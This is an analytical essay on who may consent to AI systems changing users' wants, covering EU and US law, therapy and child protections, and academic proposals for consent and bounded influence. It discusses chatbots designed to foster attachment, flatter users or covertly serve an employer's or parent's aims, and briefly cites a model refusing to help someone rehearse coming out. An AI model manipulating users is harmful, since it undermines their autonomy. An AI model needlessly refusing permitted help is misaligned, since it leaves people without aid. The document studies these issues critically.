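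A company can't escape the ban by being open about its techniques, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. The harm may be psychological and may build up slowly. Examples in the Commission's guidelines include a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, with a risk of suicidal behavior. But under the same guidelines, the ban doesn't cover a companion with human-like features that make it more engaging if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment.

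Current rules leave companies a lot of room to change what their customers want. In the month-long British trial of warm and cold chatbots, the warm ones increased people's interest in AI companionship but made no detectable difference to their emotional health. A company whose chatbot had the same effect on its customers would probably not be breaking the law.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticized a draft of the ban for covering distorted behavior but not changed preferences. They argue that a system could alter someone's preferences now and the harmful behavior might come much later. Suppose a news app gradually makes a man contemptuous of people who are short of money. He doesn't act on his contempt for three years, then cuts his struggling brother out of his will. To apply the ban, an authority would have to connect the app's technique to a decision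 made years later, and that decision to the harm.

The final text still refers to behavior. The guidelines go slightly further, including effects on how people form opinions and beliefs and mentioning values in connection with subliminal techniques. They also define an informed decision as one made with an understanding of how the AI system may affect the person's behavior. But the guidelines only interpret the ban, which still depends on a distorted decision and significant harm.

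Franklin and colleagues propose a further ban on AI systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort people's preferences. This would cover the news app from the day it started influencing the man. The ban's scope would depend heavily on the meaning of "distort", though, because a good ice cream advertisement also deliberately changes what people like. The proposal would need some test of method or harm to separate distortion from ordinary advertising.

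Fassiaux (2023) also focuses mainly on long-term effects in *Preserving Consumer Autonomy through European Union Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, and finds that EU consumer and data protection law takes too little account of how AI affects people's autonomy over time. Consumer law has one advantage over the AI Act in that it doesn't require significant harm. But it deals with what people buy, and many changes in what a person wants never affect their purchases.

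The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment added bans on AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. The recitals mention no change to the manipulation ban.

### What an adult can agree to

Article 5(1)(a) has no clause that lets a user waive it, but consent can affect whether an influence counts as manipulation. The Commission gives the example of an AI system that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language faster. If the company is open about this and users freely agree to it, the system is not manipulative.

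That seems right, and it fits the smoker who chooses a nicotine patch. But the guidelines also give the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission treats it as outside the ban because quitting is good for them and the discomfort is temporary, and the example does not mention consent.

The second chatbot resembles the husband who secretly puts something in his wife's tea. A good outcome would not excuse the husband. But Article 5(1)(a), the AI Act's main rule on manipulation, is not violated without significant harm, so a good outcome makes the smoker's permission unnecessary under that rule. Other laws, such as those on medical devices or personal data, might still protect the smoker.

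Consent plays a larger role in other EU rules. The 2026 ban on intimate images does not apply if the person shown has given free, specific, informed and explicit consent. Rules on political advertising, which took effect in October 2025, allow advertisers to use personal data to target people online only if those people supplied the data and explicitly agreed. But a voter who agrees to this use of her data has not thereby agreed to have her opinions changed.

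Consent collected by the company that wants it also needs checking. Fassiaux cites a 2020 study of websites that used the five most popular tools for asking visitors to accept tracking. Only 11.8 percent of the sites met the minimum legal requirements for valid consent. The French data protection authority fined Facebook €60 million and Google €150 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Given how companies have sought consent for cookies, it would be unwise to trust their interfaces to collect consent for changing what people want.

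Current US rules on AI influence mostly require companies to give adults a notice. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the states that have passed laws on companion chatbots. All 12 require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Washington's will also require companies to stop chatbots from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age.

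California's current law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), which the governor signed in October 2025, requires a clear notice that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was. Chatbots must repeat the notice to children every three hours, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*.

Notices like these prevent the kind of deception that r/changemyview users experienced. They do much less to limit influence, because a user can know that an AI companion is a machine without knowing what its makers designed it to encourage. People in the 2024 election experiments knew that an AI was trying to persuade them, and it often succeeded.

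An adult can also use AI to influence someone else. The AI Act's duties for those who use AI systems don't apply to individuals acting for purely personal reasons. A man who has a chatbot write messages to wear down his sister's resistance to selling their mother's house would not breach those duties, unless what he did was criminal or part of his work. The company that supplied the chatbot would still be subject to the Act.

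### Patients and the people who treat them

Under *Recital 29* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, the manipulation ban should not affect lawful medical practices, such as psychological treatment, that follow medical standards. The recital gives the explicit consent of "the individuals or their legal representatives" as an example of such a standard. Under the guidelines, a therapist could even use subliminal techniques on this basis.

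A depressed patient might reasonably want an AI to reshape her desires, just as she might want an antidepressant. If she understands the method and asks for it, banning it would not help her.

The words "or their legal representatives" are more troubling because they let a representative consent to techniques that would otherwise be suspect. Relatives authorized most lobotomies, and many countries later decided that nobody could consent to psychosurgery for someone else. National law may well protect a patient who objects, since treatment must also be lawful where it takes place, but the recital does not address objections and has nothing like the Scottish rule against operating on a patient who resists.

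The European Parliament's June 2023 draft was stricter in one respect. It put the exemption in the article itself and limited it to subliminal techniques used for "approved therapeutical purposes" with specific informed consent from the patient or a guardian. The final Act has the exemption only in a recital, which guides courts but is not binding on its own, and drops the word "approved". Either version depends on a reliable way to decide what counts as therapy, and Franklin and colleagues were uneasy even about the draft because the European Medicines Agency does not regulate digital therapeutics, meaning software that treats illness.

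In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. This gives companies considerable control over whether the FDA reviews their products. A company that sells its chatbot as a treatment for depression must meet FDA requirements. If it sells much the same chatbot as a companion that is always available, it may not have to, even though some customers will use it as a therapist.

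States have tried to close this gap. Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed the first laws aimed at mental health chatbots in 2025, and Tobey and colleagues list Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont as having followed. These laws restrict companies from presenting a chatbot as a mental health professional or as able to provide professional care. Several companion laws do the same, and Colorado's also covers chatbots presented as dietitians or lawyers.

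Rules about what a chatbot claims to be are useful because people trust professionals more, with some reason. They are less useful when a chatbot doesn't claim to be a professional but a user confides in it every night for a year. Few of the companion laws involve clinicians. Oregon's will require companies to draw on clinical expertise in deciding how a chatbot responds if a user remains suicidal after receiving crisis information, and Hawaii's calls for evidence-based ways of measuring suicidal thoughts. Both provisions concern emergencies, and neither gives clinicians a say in what a chatbot may encourage in ordinary use.

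The Commission describes a hypothetical game controlled by a headset that detects brain activity, and warns that AI could secretly train a player's brain to give up private information. The manipulation ban would apply if this caused significant harm, but it doesn't cover such headsets in general. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which includes devices that read or stimulate the brain. The recommendation covers mental privacy and freedom of thought. It may shape future laws, but it doesn't bind governments or companies, so it can't authorize or stop an intervention.

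### Parents, and what they cannot permit

California and New York both passed laws in 2026 about what chatbots may do with children, and they give parents very different powers.

California's is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. The governor signed it on September 10, and its main duties begin on July 1, 2027. OpenAI supported it, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets some limits that only a parent can change. By default, a companion chatbot may not:

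- remember a child's earlier conversations for use in later ones (with some exceptions from the age of 16)
- send notifications that prompt the child to come back
- talk with the child for more than one hour at a stretch or two hours a day

Other protections are not among the settings that parents can adjust. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, flattering the child excessively, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks or claiming to have feelings. The chatbot also may not try to diagnose or treat the child unless the FDA regulates it as a medical device for that purpose.

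This division is sensible. A father can see how long his daughter has been talking to a chatbot, and he knows whether she has homework. He is much less able to notice that the chatbot's praise has made her less interested in friends who sometimes disagree with her. He may also welcome the chatbot because it keeps her occupied. The consent of Howard Dully's father and stepmother was enough for a lobotomy when he was 12, and it is reassuring that a parent's consent will not be enough to authorize this kind of influence.

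The law lets a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher's news report describes a stronger rule, in which companies have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The crisis line option could protect a child who is afraid of her parents, but it also means that some parents will not hear about the danger.

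New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars companies from providing 12 "unsafe" features to users they know are under 18, even with a parent's consent. These features include flattery, emotional appeals, personal opinions, and any suggestion that the chatbot has a relationship with the child. The law also voids any contract waiving liability for a violation, so a company cannot rely on terms that a family accepted at sign-up. Each violation can cost up to $25,000. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on October 28, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

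The list is broad enough to forbid some things that could help. Suppose a 16-year-old has panic attacks, and her doctor recommends a chatbot that practices breathing exercises with her and remembers which ones worked last week. New York bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health from any earlier session, and the law's exceptions cover customer service and technical help but not treatment. Using that information would be illegal even if the girl, her parents and her doctor all wanted it. In California the same chatbot might be lawful if the FDA regulated it and her parents switched on its memory.

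Some of the terms are also vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). For example, a chatbot tutor that tells a boy his essay is good might be flattering him or judging it accurately. Companies worried about fines will probably make their chatbots duller with children, which may be justified given how warmth and flattery affected adults in the experiments.

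Both laws will affect adults too. In New York, a company may provide the 12 features only to people whose age it has checked, and it can't take an adult's word for it. In California, a company can either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. An adult who would rather not prove her age may therefore end up with a chatbot that doesn't flatter her without being asked whether she wants one, though she might be better off with it.

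Connecticut's law goes further and will forbid companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions, including most offers of mental health services. In Europe, Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if significant harm is likely. Authorities do not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because these people are presumed to be less able to protect themselves. The article has no provision for a parent to consent on a child's behalf.

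The Commission does not count loneliness as one of these weaknesses, because anyone can be lonely. A lonely adult has to rely on the general ban on manipulation, which has an extra condition. This is odd for companion chatbots, because their makers would have more reason to exploit loneliness than almost any other weakness.

Courts have decided less than legislatures have. Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits over their chatbots, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, and a settlement gives other families no ruling to rely on. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws. A judgment in that case could show how far ordinary consumer law already limits what a chatbot may do to its users.

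### What companies may decide

A conversation with an AI system often involves two companies. A developer such as OpenAI trains the model, and an operator builds it into a product, such as a fitness coach or a language tutor, with its own instructions. The AI Act gives duties to both. Developers that put a system on the market must build in reasonable safeguards and exclude banned uses from their terms, and the Commission expects operators not to bypass those safeguards. An operator therefore can't authorize harmful manipulation just by writing it into the instructions.

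Good intentions are not a defense either. The guidelines describe a wellness chatbot designed to keep people healthy. If it pushes vulnerable users to exercise without rest or water, and one of them could foreseeably have a heart attack, its maker may have broken the ban by failing to take precautions.

Developers have more freedom before release. They may experiment with manipulative techniques during research and development, and the Act does not cover systems built only for scientific research. The Commission adds that researchers should follow recognized ethical standards. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site about an earlier draft, called for much stricter rules. It argued that the Act should regulate any experiment that materially alters people's behavior without their informed consent, and that companies should follow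 the *Nuremberg Code* and submit to ethics boards, as medical researchers do.

The EU AI Act requires free and informed consent from people who take part in certain real-world tests before a system goes on the market. But a company that makes an existing chatbot warmer to see whether people stay longer does not need their consent under that rule. The 2012 Facebook experiment would raise much the same problem today, although data protection and consumer law might now apply to parts of it.

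California will soon come closer to independent review than this. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and outside auditors must check that it complies with the law. Adults have no similar protection when an update changes their chatbot's personality.

Developers also have their own rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how their models should behave and whose instructions they should follow. In both, the developer sets the outer limits, an operator may adjust the model within them, and a user may adjust it further within the operator's limits. Both also prohibit the model from manipulating people. An operator can give a chatbot a name, a manner and a narrow job, and a user can ask it to be blunter or to nag her about her running, but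 neither is supposed to be able to make it manipulate the user.

These documents may protect adults where the law does not, because their rules can apply without significant harm. They are limited as a form of authorization because a company can rewrite its own document whenever it likes, and because training a model to follow a rule doesn't guarantee that it will. Users also usually can't see the operator's instructions. Someone who uses a language app can't easily find out whether the operator told the model to sound hurt when she cancels.

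The table shows what each party can authorize in December 2026, with later start dates marked, and what these rules leave open.

| Who | What they can authorize | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| User (adult) | Open persuasion and mood-shaping, including subliminal methods in the EU if the company is transparent; cannot waive the EU ban on harmful manipulation | Whether consent still counts once the product has created the wish to continue |
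| Parent | In California from July 2027, longer sessions, memory and notifications, but not flattery or encouraged reliance; in New York from January 2027, none of the 12 banned features | In places without such laws, whether a parent can agree to a chatbot designed to change what a child wants |
| Clinician | In the EU, treatment with otherwise suspect techniques, if it is lawful and the patient or a legal representative explicitly consents | What to tell the patient about changes in her wants, and what to do if a representative agrees but she objects |
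| Operator | A chatbot's persona, purpose and tone, within the law and the developer's terms | Whether it must tell users what it has instructed the model to encourage |
| Developer | How warm or persuasive a model is, and experiments with manipulative techniques before release | Whether an update that changes adults' wants without clear harm needs their consent |
| State | Bans, notices, age checks and audits | How far a government may itself use AI to change what its citizens want, if no significant harm results |

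## When AI may change a user's motivations

Most current rules let a company change what adults want as long as serious harm is unlikely. Researchers have proposed stricter standards that would require a company to ask users about the change itself, limit it to a small change, or keep asking for consent while it happens.

### Asking about the change itself

Franklin and colleagues want AI developers to respect people's preferences about how their wants change, such as the smoker's objection to doctored tea. But their paper is a call for research and doesn't explain how a company would get permission. Two of them address this in a short follow-up, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022), which proposes "preference-change consent". If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences,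 it would ask for her consent before showing the item. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content.

Asking users for consent works better than discouraging change. An earlier proposal would penalize a recommender for shifting users' tastes in ways that random recommendations would not. Ashton and Franklin object that people welcome some of these shifts. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, and might be grateful if a recommender kept suggesting good mushroom recipes.

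They also admit a serious weakness: a system could change the user's higher-order preferences first and ask for consent afterwards. Suppose an app spends months persuading a man that successful people don't need many friends, then asks whether he would like help caring less about his social life. He says yes and means it. The proposal also requires a system to predict how a recommendation will change someone's tastes, which is much harder than describing what is in a film, as film ratings do.

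### Limiting how far a person can move

Kanwal and Tran would restrict the size of the change, an idea they call bounded influence. They compare a person's preferences with a baseline, meaning how those preferences would have developed if the system had behaved in some other way. The divergence at time *t* is

Δ(*t*) = *d*( E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>*t*</sub>], E<sub>π₀</sub>[θ<sub>*t*</sub>] )

Here θ<sub>*t*</sub> stands for her preferences at that time, π for how the system actually behaves, and π₀ for the baseline behavior. E is the expected value, which is needed because nobody can predict exactly how she will change, and *d* is some measure of the distance between her preferences under the two behaviors. The divergence may not exceed a maximum at any time, and its total over the whole period may not exceed a fixed budget.

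Suppose a woman's interest in AI companionship would stay at 20 on a 100-point scale if she didn't use a certain app. The table uses invented numbers to show the divergence for two versions of the app.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual version | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Sudden version | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

With a maximum of 5 and a budget of 25, the gradual version breaks the rule in week 3 and the sudden one never does. Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum to limit how fast people change, but their formula limits how far someone may be from the baseline at any moment. To limit speed, they would have to cap how much the divergence grows from one week to the next, which is an easy change.

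Other problems are harder, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge several of them. They leave open how to choose the baseline, the distance measure and the budget. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention fails for addiction. A treatment that cures a heavy smoker moves her far from where she would otherwise have been, so a small budget would forbid it. The measure also ignores direction, so making the woman 8 points keener on AI companions counts the same as making her 8 points less keen.

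Kanwal and Tran add other constraints that could help. One is that the person should approve of what happened, judged by the preferences she has at the end. But a system that caused her to approve would still meet this constraint.

### Consent that a user can take back

Hine's *Informed Digital Consent for Use of AI Systems* borrows the standard of sexual consent that many American universities teach. Consent must be a clear yes from someone who understands what they are agreeing to. It covers a specific activity, so a company that changes the activity has to ask again. The user can withdraw consent at any time. A company also can't make consent a condition of using a service unless the AI is integral to it.

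Hine's most useful addition is that agreeing to a risk does not mean agreeing to the harm. If a platform notices that a user is becoming more polarized, it should tell her and invite her to reconsider, even if it warned her at the start. The terms of service that Facebook relied on in 2012 included no such notice or invitation.

Hine wants users to complete a short course before using a platform that shapes what they see, with a refresher about once a year, and wants an independent body to run the courses. The practical burden would be enormous, since Facebook alone had 2.7 billion monthly users in 2020. Many users would also click through the course as quickly as they could. The right to withdraw protects only people who still want to withdraw. Hine observes that someone too drunk to understand can't consent to sex, and applies this to users who don't understand an AI system. The comparison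 also suggests a worry about users who want to continue because of the product's influence on them, although a month with a friendly chatbot has a much milder effect than being drunk.

The consent settings that companies already offer mostly don't address changes to a user's motivations. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) audited the documented settings of 30 AI products in October 2026. Companies documented the default for only 40 percent of the settings. The researchers' own scheme covers what data an AI agent may collect and use, and when it may act. They point out that a system can honor a user's choice and still undermine her autonomy through leading responses.

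One of their prototypes shows how renewed consent could work. Six months after a user signs up for a productivity assistant, the company adds two tools, one of which tracks behavior in the background. Both stay off until the user approves them. A company could also keep a warmer personality off until the user approves it.

### A graded test

None of these proposals gives a good way to decide which influences need formal consent and which need only honesty. Medical law has had to make a similar distinction. In December 1971, a Minnesota state hospital began a series of 20 electroshock treatments on Dwight Price, a minor whom a court had committed, against his mother's express wishes. In *Price v. Sheppard* (1976), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the doctor was immune from a lawsuit, but it set a new procedure for future patients who refused intrusive treatment or could not consent to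 it. The hospital would have to ask a judge, who would appoint someone to represent the patient and then weigh the need for treatment against its intrusiveness.

The opinion lists six factors for the judge:

- how much the treatment changes behavior and mental activity, and for how long
- the risk of side effects
- how experimental it is
- whether the state's doctors accept it
- how far it intrudes into the body, and how much it hurts
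- whether the patient is able to decide

Yetka placed treatments on a scale that ran from changing a patient's surroundings, through drugs and electroshock, to psychosurgery. Mild tranquilizers and therapies that need the patient's cooperation did not require a hearing.

A similar scale could work for AI, with some different questions. Bodily intrusion hardly matters for a chatbot, but the asker's interests matter a great deal and are not on Yetka's list. The six questions below are inferred from the medical history and are not an established legal or ethical standard.

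- **How easily can the person undo the change?** A clinician can turn down a stimulator, but nobody can repair a lobotomy. Lost savings and broken friendships count too.
- **Does the influence bypass reasoning?** A patient in therapy can reject a suggestion she thinks is foolish. She can't argue with an electrode.
- **How uncertain are the effects?** The Michigan and California judges both worried that surgeons could not tell patients what psychosurgery would do.
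- **Does the person depend on whoever is asking?** John Doe's doctors had influence over his release, and Gretchen Reb was trying to keep her husband.
- **Who gains?** The superintendent in Devon expected lobotomy to make his wards easier to run.
- **Can the person still object afterwards?** Wilma Rogers could say that her lobotomies had failed. Many patients no longer cared enough to complain.

The answers should decide how much permission an influence needs. They should not be added up as points, because a company could then make up for a user's dependence on it by being very sure of its effects. George Annas warned in the 1970s that psychosurgery would become more dangerous to society if it worked reliably.

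If an influence works through reasons a person can examine, and its effects fade when it stops, honesty about who is speaking and what they want is enough. Specific consent should be required if the influence aims to change wants in some other way, or goes on for months. That consent should expire, so the company has to ask again after the user has spent some time away from the product. Independent review should also be required if the effects are very uncertain, or if whoever is asking has power over the person or gains from the change at that person's expense. If someone with the capacity to decide refuses, nobody should be able to authorize anything beyond open argument.

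The reviewers' own ties matter. Dwight Price's mother had arranged for an outside psychiatrist to examine him, and her side later suggested that the psychiatrist had not told her he sometimes consulted for the same hospital. The judges saw no sign of collusion, since the psychiatrist had advised trying drugs for longer, but a mother deciding whether to trust his opinion would want to know about his work for the hospital.

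### Four requests

The table applies the six questions to four invented cases.

| | A smoker asks for help to stop wanting cigarettes | A companion app aims to increase attachment | An employer's assistant raises enthusiasm for work | A parent asks a tutor to change a teenager's ambitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo? | Yes, unfortunately | Unclear after months of use | The mood, perhaps; the missed evenings, no | Harder once he has dropped subjects |
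| Bypasses reasoning? | Not if it uses her own reasons | Largely | Partly | Depends on the method |
| Uncertain effects? | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Depends on the asker? | No | Increasingly | Yes, for income | Yes, for almost everything |
| Who gains? | The smoker | Mainly the company | Mainly the employer | Possibly only the parent |
| Can still object? | Yes | Yes, but may not want to | Yes, at some risk | Yes, if he knows about it |

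The smoker's own permission is necessary, and for an open conversation it is enough. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that uses motivational interviewing, a method that suits her well. A counselor using this method asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change and avoids telling them what to do. The team tried the chatbot on 106 smokers, most of whom doubted they could quit. A week after one conversation, their average confidence that they could quit had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 10. They also thought quitting was slightly more important, but their readiness to quit right away had not changed significantly. The study had no comparison group, and the team paid the participants.

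Those smokers differed from the woman in this case because the study did not require them to want to quit. They had agreed to take part in research, and the chatbot was meant to move ambivalent smokers toward a decision. A company that did this to smokers who had come for help with something else would need to ask their permission. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025) studied a service for people already trying to quit, but it included only 23 smokers and mainly tested whether the service was practical and acceptable.

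Review should cover the product, not a smoker's decision to quit. Ali's team had a second model check each reply for harmful content, including suggestions to smoke. About 14 percent of their participants became less confident, and a reviewer could ask what the service does for people whose confidence falls. The smoker's consent also covers only cigarettes. If the chatbot finds that she smokes to get away from her desk, it needs her consent again before it tries to change her attitude to her job.

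The companion app also needs the user's permission, specifically for the attachment. Agreeing to chat with a friendly AI is different from agreeing to a design that will make her miss it. Some adults might knowingly accept such a design. A widower may want something to come home to, and it would be presumptuous to forbid it because other people find it sad.

But his permission isn't enough to cover all his later use of the app, because the company profits from his attachment and that attachment affects whether he agrees to continue. In a four-week British trial, Kirk and colleagues found that users rated warm chatbots no more helpful than cold ones. Over the month, users felt less understood by the AI, and this decline was faster with warm chatbots, while their sadness at parting from the AI grew. A company therefore can't assume that people need to become attached to get help, or that growing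 attachment means the relationship is going well.

Reviewers could require a trial of several months that compares the warmer version with a less warm one and measures friendships and well-being as well as user ratings. If the warmer version increased attachment and improved nothing else, reviewers should not let the company make it the default. The company could still offer it to adults who asked for it, and check whether they still want it after a break from using it. The break should last longer than a few days, because users may miss it most at the start.

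Users disagree about whether an AI should act human, so no single default would suit all of them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote about how an AI should behave. Of those who mentioned human-like behavior, 131 wanted it, 76 rejected it and 22 had mixed feelings. Some distinguished between a default and a request, writing that an AI should never sound human unless someone asked it to.

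Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant for writing reports and instructs it to make employees more enthusiastic about their jobs. Each employee's permission is necessary, but it isn't enough while the company controls her pay and promotion. She may agree to seem cooperative, as John Doe did. Hine notes that European data protection law already calls for special care when one side has much more power.

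Some employees would welcome an assistant that helped them enjoy a dull job, since work takes up much of the week. But Kanwal and Tran describe someone who works to support her family and whose job starts to undermine that commitment. An assistant that made her happy to stay late could worsen the conflict while hiding it from her. It could also keep her content in a job she ought to leave.

Reviewers the employer didn't choose, such as staff representatives with outside advice, could read the assistant's instructions, which employees usually can't see. They should make sure managers never learn who declined, and check whether people are working longer hours. They could also ask whether the employer had tried paying more or replacing a bad manager. With those protections, a feature that each employee chooses to switch on seems acceptable. A hidden instruction seems unacceptable even if surveys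 show everyone is happier.

Suppose a 15-year-old wants to be a chef, and his mother asks his AI tutor to make him want to be a doctor. Parents often try to influence their children's ambitions, and she is free to tell him her concerns about a chef's working hours. He needs her permission to use the tutor at all, but the tutor must not try to change his ambitions unless he also knows about her request and agrees to it.

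The National Commission's psychosurgery rules gave a mature minor a veto even when both parents consented. An after-school conversation with an AI does not need the court hearing that those rules also required, but a mature minor should still have the veto. Yetka's procedure barred anyone responsible for a patient's commitment from representing him at the hearing. Similarly, a mother who wants an AI to change her son's motivations should not be the only person speaking for him.

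Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI system in education with a human tutor. A good human tutor might describe a doctor's work and arrange a visit to a hospital. But it would be odd and rather unpleasant if the tutor spent two years greeting every biology question with delight and every mention of cooking with faint boredom because the boy's mother had told them to. The boy could ask a human tutor whether his mother was behind this, and an AI tutor should have to answer the same question truthfully.

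A teacher or careers adviser could check that the tutor covers several careers fairly and that the boy knows what his mother asked for. If he refuses, the tutor can go on teaching him biology. If his ambition endangers him, for example because he is starving himself to become a model, his mother needs help from a doctor rather than a tutor.

### Conversation is not surgery

The strongest objection to all this is that talking to someone is very different from operating on them. The N.Y.U. comment on *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health* describes psychosurgery as the most drastic means of affecting behavior, because it brings immediate, extensive and irreversible change that the patient can't resist. No chatbot experiment has found anything comparable. Most measured effects were modest, many faded, and users could argue back or close the window.

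People also persuade each other all the time without signed consent forms. A rule requiring approval before a chatbot could try to change what anyone wants would apply even to a chatbot that argued for eating less meat, and officials would then be deciding which arguments people could hear. The Michigan judges defended a person's ability to generate ideas, which depends partly on hearing ideas from others.

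Strict rules can also get in the way of help that people want, as the California judges recognized in *Aden*. A participant in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study described being frustrated when a model refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Such a rehearsal could change how someone feels and what they dare to do, which is why they would want it. If a panel had to approve each conversation, its decision would come long after the person needed the help.

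These objections rule out treating every persuasive conversation like a medical procedure. They are less convincing against rules for products designed to change what people want, for four reasons, some stronger than others.

One difference between AI and lobotomy is scale. Walter Freeman had to operate on his patients one at a time, and a hospital superintendent like Max Witte could refuse him. A company can change how a chatbot talks to millions of people in an afternoon. Scale alone does not make an influence wrong, since popular novels also reach millions. But it makes review practical, because reviewing a design carefully once can protect everyone who uses it without interrupting their conversations.

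Personalization is a weaker reason to require consent than many people assume. Kirk and colleagues gave some of their chatbots access to users' earlier conversations and found mostly no difference. The British persuasion study likewise found little benefit from giving models personal information. However, *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports that shared opinions are central to which chatbots people prefer, and calls for explicit consent to personalization. A system that learned to agree with each user might gain a good deal of trust.

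Concealment is more serious, because a chatbot user may have no reason to suspect that the assistant's cheerfulness serves the employer. A friend who wants something usually reveals it eventually, and even a badly informed surgical patient knows that somebody is going to operate. Disclosure easily removes the problem and burdens speech much less than a ban would.

The best reason to hold a chatbot to a stricter consent standard than a passing salesman is that people talk to it repeatedly. In Kirk's study, warm chatbots detectably increased people's desire for AI companionship only when people talked to them repeatedly. A course of medication or a brain stimulator also acts over time, so either is a closer medical comparison than a lobotomy.

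Review can also be fairly light. A university board approved the chatbot study of personality and opinions. The researchers chose topics that were not very polarizing, ended each conversation after five minutes, and told participants afterwards that the chatbot had instructions to support a particular view. Participants could then withdraw their data, but doing so would not reverse any change in their opinions, so the time limit and the choice of topics probably protected them more than the option to withdraw.

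### When the effects reach other people

Even perfect consent from every user would leave out people who never use the product. Suppose 29 of the 30 teenagers in a class agree to have AI companions, and some of them lose interest in going out. The thirtieth, who said no, now has fewer people to go out with, even though what she wants hasn't changed.

Kanwal and Tran argue that when people's preferences develop together, designers can't understand an AI system's effects by looking at one person at a time. They cite research in which AI tools improved individuals' creative work but made the work as a whole less diverse. Each writer may have been right to use the tool, even though readers ended up with stories that were more alike.

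Public opinion can change in this way too. In Kirk's trial, a month of using warm chatbots raised participants' belief that AI really is conscious by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, though most participants still doubted it. Such beliefs could affect which legal protections voters want for AI systems, and any resulting laws would apply to everyone.

Surveys can't supply a user's missing consent, because even a majority can't consent for everyone else. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study, 18 percent of people objected to AI being biased or influencing users, about 1 percent wanted it to influence them, and most did not mention the subject. The participants were English-speaking survey workers who wrote a few sentences each, so the figures suggest which way opinion leans but not what a majority thinks.

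A legislature can decide on behalf of people who disagree, which makes it a better authority for effects on a whole society. It can permit a product, set conditions or forbid it. But permission to sell a companion app is not consent from the widower who downloads it, so he still has to be asked. Using a product may also have shaped voters' views of it, so a legislature's approval can have the same problem as one person's consent.

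A legislature could reduce that problem by requiring companies to try a major change on volunteers first, keep a comparison group on the old version, and publish the results before most people have used the new one. The comparison group would also provide the baseline that Kanwal and Tran's measure needs. Approval could expire after a few years, and the reviewers should include people who don't use the product.

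This arrangement would not be enough if the government itself wanted to change what people want, for example with a free AI tutor that made children more patriotic. The government would then propose, approve and benefit from the change. At a minimum, such a plan would need reviewers whom the government could not appoint or dismiss, and families would need to be free to refuse the tutor without losing their children's schooling.
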